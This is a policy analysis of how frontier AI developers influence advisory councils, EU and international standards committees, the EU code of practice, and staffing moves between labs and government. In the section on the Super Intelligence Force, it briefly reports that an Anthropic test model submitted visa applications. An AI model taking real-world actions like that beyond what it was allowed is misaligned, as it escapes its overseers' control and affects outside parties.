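Advisory bodies give companies seats so that they will share their knowledge, but companies do not always do so. Vergnolle (2023), in *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act*, found that some industry members of EU expert groups attended but would not answer questions. Such members learn what officials and critics are thinking without sharing what they know themselves.

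Vergnolle recommended a group of about 30 independent experts and representatives of civil society organisations, national regulators and the Commission to help enforce the EU's law on online platforms. The platforms would have no seats. Vergnolle's report aimed to get civil society groups more involved, so it was unlikely to recommend seats for companies. Company representatives on an advisory body may stay silent for ordinary reasons, such as a lawyer's instructions, but the body could still make answering reasonable questions a condition of membership and record any refusals.

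### A science council made up of executives

PCAST is the clearest case of a government replacing academics with executives. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*, which reprints an article from *Nature*, compares it with the two councils before it:

| Council | Members, without the chairs | Academic researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's first term | 13 | 7 | 54% |
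| Biden | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Trump's second term, March 2026 | 13 | 1 | 8% |

The council's only academic is John Martinis, a Nobel-winning physicist. The executive order that created the council requires its members to have "diverse perspectives and expertise", according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026). Trump can still appoint up to 11 more people, but even if all of them were academics, academics would make up only half of the council.

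Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, notes that industry members of earlier councils were usually heads of research or chief technology officers rather than chief executives. Only two members in Trump's first term were chief executives. The change matters because the best argument for including insiders is what they know, and a chief scientist knows more about how models behave than a chief executive does. Meta's seat, for example, belongs to Mark Zuckerberg and not to Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

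In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force asked this council for a report on the risks of AI, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Zuckerberg and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, will therefore help advise the government on how far companies such as Meta and Google should be accountable for their models.

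PCAST's members may not write much of its reports. Subcommittees do most of PCAST's work, and staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, largely prepare the reports. Those staff could review the evidence carefully whatever the members think, but the members and chairs still influence which questions the staff study and which recommendations are kept.

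Outsiders may also find the process hard to follow. Representative Valerie Foushee complained to the administration that there were no recent public records of the council's membership or progress, and that the newest material on the relevant website dated from 2021. The March announcement identified the members, but readers of the finished report will also want to know who worked on the accountability chapter.

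### Officials without company seats

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

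None of them represents a developer, though Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz for years. That firm helps fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns for light national rules on AI. A membership list that gives only current jobs doesn't show such past ties.

*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Force has no authority from Congress. In the week of their first official meeting, its leaders nonetheless told AI companies that late reporting of incidents and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

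Developers can influence the Force without belonging to it. Michael is designing a system for labs to report breaches and other problems, so officials will depend on what the labs choose to report. The deadlines for the White House accord resulted from a December meeting between the Force and the six companies that had signed the accord. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned private meetings more often than almost any other channel of influence. Trump promised that the Force would also consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). A published list of meetings would show whether the companies got more of the Force's time than these groups did.

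A body that keeps companies out can still be subject to political influence. The Commerce Department's small centre for testing new AI models is meant to be independent, but in November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) reported that the centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. An administration that wants the United States to win the AI race has its own reasons to prefer reassuring test results.

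### Whether membership changed the advice

Nobody can observe what a body would have recommended without particular members, so there is no direct way to tell whether they changed its advice. The next best evidence comes from comparing the recommendations with what the members or their employers had already said.

#### The Homeland Security framework

In November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published a framework of responsibilities for everyone involved in using AI in critical infrastructure. The department asked developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to support independent assessment of the riskiest models. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas praised the "extensive collaboration" with a board that included developers, according to Defense One (2024).

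OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all had seats on the board, had already accepted most of the framework. In July 2023 they had all promised the White House that outsiders would test their models. When Amodei joined the board, he said Anthropic had long argued for safety tests of frontier systems. The framework is therefore consistent with the suspicion that developers steer such bodies towards what they already do.

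But other members could also see their own priorities in the framework. Maya Wiley, who led a coalition of civil rights groups, joined to raise the danger of bias, and the framework recommended that developers test for bias and protect privacy. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reported that the whole framework was voluntary. Its voluntary status is weak evidence of lobbying, because the department had little legal power to impose duties on AI developers, whoever sat on its board.

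Over nine months of access to a cabinet secretary, the developers obtained a voluntary document from a government that was about to leave office. The board had hardly any time to follow up. On 20 January 2025, the new administration removed the members of all the department's advisory committees, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The memo described in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* does not name the AI board. Trump also revoked the order behind the board that day.

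#### The UN body and the missing agency

In May 2023, before Murati joined the UN's High-level Advisory Body, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would probably need an international authority, like the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect systems and require audits. The UN body considered such an agency, but its final report in September 2024 did not recommend creating one yet. The report said that stronger institutions might become necessary if the risks grew. It proposed a scientific panel, regular talks between governments, a fund and a small coordinating office.

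Murati may have argued for her employer's proposal without success, or she may never have raised it, since she was there in a personal capacity. A sceptic could add that a company can safely propose an agency it doesn't expect to be created.

The UN advisory body's recommendations look close to Google's preferences. In June 2023, Google had advised the US government to work through existing regulators with some central coordination, rather than create a single department for AI. The UN body, co-chaired by Google's James Manyika, later recommended a small office to coordinate existing efforts. But Google's advice concerned domestic regulation, and powerful governments were also reluctant to give a new international agency authority over AI. A co-chair without industry ties would have faced the same reluctance. The body's 39 members also included Abeba Birhane, a sharp academic critic of AI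 companies' influence.

#### A test in the making

PCAST's coming report will allow a better comparison, because several people responsible for it have already taken clear positions. PCAST co-chair David Sacks dismissed fears about AI in September, saying "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. He and Jensen Huang, another PCAST member, have signed the accord, which relies on companies to check themselves.

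A report that went beyond the accord, for instance by recommending binding tests, would be good evidence that the members had not simply written down their own preferences. A report that endorsed the accord would be harder to interpret. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told *Nature* that the council's membership has historically reflected the president's priorities. If Trump chose people who already agreed with him, their advice would match both their interests and his, and they might have had no influence.

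#### What drug committees show

Researchers can measure the effect of membership more directly in medicine, where committees of outside experts vote on whether the US Food and Drug Administration should approve a drug. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed more than 15,000 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial tie only to the company behind the drug had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds. Members who also had ties to the company's competitors showed no clear bias.

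An earlier study, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (Lurie et al., 2006), looked at 221 meetings. Excluding members with conflicts would often have made the vote less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed which side had the majority.

Some arithmetic shows how both findings can be true. If a member without ties has a 50% chance of voting for the company, a member with ties has a 60% chance if their odds are 1.5 times as high, and an 83% chance if their odds are five times as high. Three members with ties would then add between 0.3 and 1 vote on average, which would rarely change the outcome on a board of 22 people. If 12 of 13 members had ties, they would add between 1.2 and 4 votes, which would often change the outcome.

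Drug committees are an imperfect comparison for AI advisory bodies. A drug committee considers one company's product, so ties to several rivals may partly cancel out, but ties to several AI labs would not when the question is whether governments should regulate all of them. AI advisory bodies also tend to write reports by consensus, so one well-informed member could persuade the rest without a vote. Still, the drug studies are good evidence that both financial ties and the number of members who have them matter. On those grounds, PCAST is a bigger worry than the UN body or the Homeland Security board.

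### People who move between labs and government

Developers also influence governments, and learn from them, when people change jobs. The traffic goes both ways:

| Person | Government role | Role at a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute from April 2024 | Led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021; joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 |
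| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the same institute, until February 2025 | Joined Anthropic in 2025 |
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the National Security Agency until February 2024 | Joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 |
| Jade Leung | Joined the British government's AI safety team in 2023 | Had worked on governance at OpenAI |
| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister until July 2024 | Became an adviser to Anthropic in October 2025 |
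| Dean Ball | White House adviser on AI, April to August 2025 | At OpenAI by July 2026 |

Some people advise a government while working for an AI developer. In June 2025, the US Army commissioned Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, and Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, as reserve officers to advise it on technology part-time. Both kept their company jobs.

Governments need some people from AI labs because few others have trained or tested a frontier model. A testing institute that refused to hire from the labs would struggle to understand the models it was testing. But officials may be lenient with a company they used to work for or hope to join.

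#### Cooling-off rules

American officials who join the government from a company must normally stay out of specific matters involving that company, such as a contract, for a year. They may not work on matters that affect their own investments unless they sell those investments or get a waiver. In 2025, the White House gave David Sacks waivers to work on AI and cryptocurrency policy while he kept some related investments.

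Senior officials who leave government generally may not lobby their old department for a year. Officials are also permanently banned from representing a company in a specific case they handled in government. Neither rule stops them from taking a job at a developer. The permanent ban does not cover general policy, so someone who helped write a national AI strategy can advise a lab on that strategy as soon as they leave.

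Britain's rules depend more on reputation. A committee that vetted former ministers' jobs advised Sunak not to lobby the government for Anthropic until two years after he left office. He had hosted the first international AI safety summit and knew a lot about official thinking on AI. The committee could not punish him if he ignored the advice.

Research on other regulators suggests that how the prospect of a future job affects officials' decisions depends on what the employer is looking for. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed 336 lawyers at the US securities regulator. The evidence mostly fitted the idea that lawyers hoping to move to private practice enforce the law more aggressively to show their skill, though lawyers based in Washington were a partial exception. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors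 to Regulatory Capture?*, found the opposite at the US patent office, where examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

A government scientist who tests models is in some ways like the securities lawyers, since finding a flaw that a lab missed is a good way to impress that lab. An official who decides whether to block a model is more like the patent examiner, because the company wants a particular decision. Cooling-off periods therefore seem more useful for officials who make such decisions than for scientists who run tests.

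#### Dean Ball's proposal and his career

Before he entered government, Ball proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government license private bodies to oversee AI developers. Developers could choose whether to join one. Those that joined and met a higher standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers did with their models. Several of these bodies would compete, and the government could compare their methods.

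Developers might choose the most lenient overseer. Ball included safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and he proposed limits on industry staff in the private regulators. The limits would make it harder for a lab's former employees to take over the body that supervises it. They would also shrink an already small pool of qualified people, so a regulator might become more independent but less able to understand the models.

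Ball's affiliations at the time included Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private oversight of this kind. He then advised the White House, where he helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, and by July 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures. His staffing limits would not have affected these moves, because they apply to the private regulators, not government advisers.

Ball had published the idea of protection against lawsuits before he joined either the government or OpenAI, and he had doubted the value of a central AI regulator for much longer than he had worked for a lab. OpenAI would benefit from that protection, so a suspicious reader might see his job there as a reward, but a simpler explanation is that companies, like presidents, prefer to hire people who already agree with them. A cooling-off period would have delayed his move to OpenAI but would not have changed the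 advice he had already given.

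## Developers in the writing of standards and codes of practice

Officials can ignore a company's advice, but a company that helps draft a technical standard may be writing the test its own products will have to pass. AI laws tend to use broad terms. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level but does not define that level. The people who write the standard have to decide what counts as acceptable. Most companies will then follow the standard because that is the easiest way to show that they comply with the law.

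### How a standard acquires legal force

The European Commission described the European route in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The EU passes a law with general requirements.
2. The Commission asks a recognised standards organisation to turn them into technical specifications. For the AI Act it chose CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards institutes.
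3. A committee of experts writes the drafts. The committee for AI is called JTC 21.
4. Anyone can comment on a finished draft, and the national institutes then vote on it.
5. The Commission checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is now a "harmonised standard".
6. A company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that regulators assume it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers.

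The EU's highest court has ruled that harmonised standards "form part of EU law", as the European Ombudsman notes in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Parliament or a national government can still object after publication, and the Commission can then withdraw the reference to the standard.

JTC 21's work for the act covers high-risk systems. For general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude, the act provides for a code of practice, which developers can use until a harmonised standard exists. A developer that follows the code can point to it to demonstrate compliance, but is not presumed to comply. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* warns that following the code does not conclusively prove compliance with the law.

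Signing still has large practical benefits. Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Fines for developers of these models can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or €1.2 billion for a company with revenue of €40 billion.

### The European code of practice

Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the code from September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment, according to Euronews (2025). No company formally wrote the text, but developers tried to influence the experts through comments, lobbying and meetings of their own.

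Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl, describes those meetings. The Commission invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported list. About 350 other organisations could attend only the larger meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance and vote on them, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, and could react only with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

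Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but they needed fewer allies than campaigners did because they could question the chairs directly, while a campaigner's question first had to win enough support from other participants.

#### What changed between drafts

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 |
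|---|---|---|
| Datasets bought or taken from others | Check them for copyright problems | Make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information |
| Uses of the model that infringe copyright | Prohibit them | Make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" |
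| Performance indicators | Included | Dropped, with stronger reporting duties instead |

The last change comes from the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the investigation reports the others. It also found that Google and Microsoft had asked in confidential papers for weaker copyright duties. The two companies may have persuaded the chairs, but the chairs were also under pressure from the Commission, which had promised no "extra burden" on companies, and from the American government, which wanted the act delayed.

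According to *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025), Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process over the "exorbitant weight" of industry. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would be even weaker without them. A worried employee at an AI lab faces much the same choice between leaving and staying.

#### The complaints and the Commission's answer

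In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published in June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of again giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting ended. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory also prepared a complaint to the Ombudsman about the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the process. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while it was helping the Commission. The consultancies mostly organised meetings, but insiders said they also summarised written comments for the drafters, a task in which small choices can matter.

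The Commission had explained at the start that model providers would have their own workshops because the code was mainly for them. The AI Act supports this, since it lets officials invite all providers to help draw up a code and gives everyone else a supporting role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. These points justify holding the workshops, but not keeping the minutes from other participants. Sources told the investigators that the minutes had been withheld despite a promise to share them.

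#### Who signed

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, told IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, that "model providers obtained important concessions". But he also thought the final text contained important protections for copyright and fundamental rights.

| Developer | Decision |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Signed the whole code |
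| xAI | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |
| Meta | Refused |

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). Outlook Business (2025) reported that xAI considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful.

A voluntary code gives developers bargaining power that they lack over a law, because the drafters have wasted their time if developers refuse to sign. A civil society representative so expected the drafters to concede "enough to get them to sign". Meta was on the list for the provider workshops and saw the text move towards its position, but still refused to sign.

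Refusing to sign a code of practice does not exempt a company from the EU AI Act, and this has mattered more since August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the EU's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

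The code had 26 signatories when Kroet (2025) reported the first list. By September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. All the large American signatories remained, Meta still had not signed, and no Chinese developer had joined.

Signatories also have a continuing role in how officials apply the code, through a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. Outsiders help to interpret it too. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which explains a short commitment about who inside a company must manage systemic risk. The report divides the job into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, with a detailed checklist. It draws on legal interpretation and on practice in other safety-critical industries, so AI companies'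 existing practices need not determine how every clause is interpreted.

### Who sits on the standards committees

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the members of JTC 21, the committee writing Europe's AI standards, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identities. The Commission told the Ombudsman that even its own officials could see only which national institute had appointed each expert, not the expert's employer.

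For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), researchers searched LinkedIn and public documents and found 143 people who said they were involved:

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of this sample. In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) agreed that industry had a majority and said the committee had over 200 experts. A year later, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. The sample and the questionnaire may differ because consultants described themselves as independent, or because people who advertise their work on LinkedIn are more likely to be in business. If the committee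 had exactly 200 members, the 78 in the sample from companies and consultancies would be 39% of it. The true share could be between 39% and 68%, depending on how many of the 57 members missing from the sample also worked for companies or consultancies.

Few of these people work for frontier developers. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees in the sample, and Google had at least one. More than half of the corporate members came from European firms in fields such as medical devices and telecoms, whose interests may differ from those of frontier developers. JTC 21 is better evidence of industry's influence in general than of frontier developers' influence.

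#### Numbers, drafts and costs

A multinational can join the national institute of every country where it has a branch, and so place several people on the committee. One expert described hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions: "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." That is one anonymous account, though a former consumer representative had seen something similar.

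Companies can also supply the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, explained that a group often starts with an empty page and asks for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and set the terms of the discussion.

Civil society groups that want to help write standards have to pay membership fees to a national institute and give up an expert's time for years. The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. The trade unions' body, ETUC, receives about €366,000 a year and the consumers' body about €1.37 million, for work on standards of every kind. The Commission says such grants cover most of the organisations' costs. Two of the four have real influence in JTC 21. Small Business Standards leads the working group drafting the standard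 on risk management, and ETUC leads a group on making the committee more inclusive. University researchers and small human rights groups have no such grant.

Delay has made it harder for newcomers to join. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of "already-active experts" would finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to have standards ready by the end of 2026. The EU has since postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027 and for those inside regulated products to August 2028 (Yicai, 2026). The committee therefore has less reason to hurry than it did when it limited the work to this group.

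#### Conflicts of interest

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would shut out every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of "much needed technical industry expertise".

That is a good argument against excluding people with conflicts, but the campaigners had also asked for the experts' employers and the consultants' clients to be made public, which would exclude nobody. Even the Homeland Security board in Washington published its members' employers. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect of such disclosure on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

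On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

#### The international committee

ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, run a similar committee called SC 42. Its members are national institutes with one vote each, and developers take part through national delegations. The committee's first chair, Wael Diab, worked for Huawei. Nobody appears to have published a count of its corporate participants.

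SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Anthropic obtained a certificate for it in January 2025. According to JTC 21's chair, global companies would like Europe to stay close to such international standards so that they can use one set of procedures everywhere. But the Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's requirement on quality management, partly because "risk" means different things in the standard and the act. ISO's usual definition concerns uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, whereas the act is about harm to people. A company could manage the first kind of risk well and still neglect the second. The decision shows that the Commission's review can block a standard that industry would have found convenient.

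### NIST's consortium and the Frontier Model Forum

American standards on AI are voluntary, but state laws have begun to refer to them. Texas gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows a risk framework from NIST (the US standards institute) or a similar framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks.

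In February 2024, NIST launched a consortium of more than 200 organisations to support its US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta joined, along with universities and civil society groups. In July, the institute published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, followed by a revised draft in January 2025. The consortium's contribution is hard to identify because NIST issued the drafts in its own name and also took public comments.

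*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) noted that the American, British and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers, and that critics feared their closeness to industry might affect their impartiality. The clearest pressure on the consortium, however, came from the government. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members a new agreement that removed references to AI safety and fairness and asked them to reduce "ideological bias".

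The Frontier Model Forum openly represents AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It has published reports on how to write a safety framework and test for dangerous capabilities, and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities that outsiders could hardly have shared for them.

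The Forum's reports are not binding, but a report that the largest developers have agreed on is an obvious source for California officials who want to know the industry's best practices. The companies could then influence what the law requires of them without attending any public meetings. They would have less influence if NIST or an international committee had already published something stricter.

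### Who brings evidence to regulators

Anyone can comment on a proposed US rule, so the comments offer a rare chance to compare what developers and outsiders contribute. In a November 2026 study, Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments and discarded duplicates from mass campaigns and comments under two pages, most of which came from individuals. They used one AI model to extract the citations from the remaining 2,664 comments and another to help classify the sources, and checked samples by hand. They then compared types of commenter statistically, controlling for the length of each comment, the organisation behind it and the proposal it addressed.

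Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited laws and court cases at more than three times the rate of businesses, so firms may leave the legal arguments to their associations. Businesses did not cite their own work unusually often, although the team had expected them to. 38 organisations, including universities and civil society groups as well as companies, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

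A campaign group can cite fifty sources that all support its position, so Tran and colleagues are too generous when they call civil society groups "honest brokers" for citing many kinds of source. Their study counted citations and did not examine how commenters used them or whether the comments persuaded regulators. The count could also miss the most valuable thing a developer might submit, an account of an unpublished test, because that needs no citation.

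### What developers know, tested on one clause

The best argument for letting developers draft standards and codes is that they hold the test data. They know which dangers they can measure, how long a test takes and which requirements would produce paperwork without making a model safer. An outsider might demand a precise score for a danger that nobody can yet score reliably.

The clause on large-scale illegal discrimination is a useful test of this argument because Google and Microsoft asked for a change to it in identical words and got it. Developers had to assess this risk under the second draft, but under the third they had to consider it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

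Developers' special knowledge does little to justify the change. They can measure some forms of bias in a model, and Anthropic has published results from such tests. They know much less about whether a bank that uses the model turns down qualified minority applicants, because the bank has those records. That would be a reason to make developers test the model and banks check their decisions, rather than to make the developer's part optional.

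According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters' explanation was that companies that build on a model should answer for uses that infringe human rights, because the model's developer may not know about them. A lawyer or a campaigner can judge this argument about responsibility as well as an engineer can.

There was also a legal argument for the change, since the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and a much weaker model can discriminate too. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act wrote to the Commission of their "grave concern" that the drafts were weakening it. Another complaint, from a member, led the Ombudsman to ask the Commission about possible discrepancies between the code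 and the act, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

The final code partly reversed the change. Its list of risks that every signatory must assess still leaves out discrimination, but developers must also draw up their own list of risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic". A developer must therefore consider discrimination but can conclude that it does not qualify. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 had objected to the third draft because it left such decisions to the companies. The companies still make these decisions under the final code, but the AI Office can now demand to see their reasoning.

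Developers' knowledge would matter more in a clause about how to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, because the methods are new and much of the data is secret. The chairs could still check a company's claims by requiring any company requesting a change on technical grounds to submit the supporting test results, and by letting independent experts see them before the next draft.
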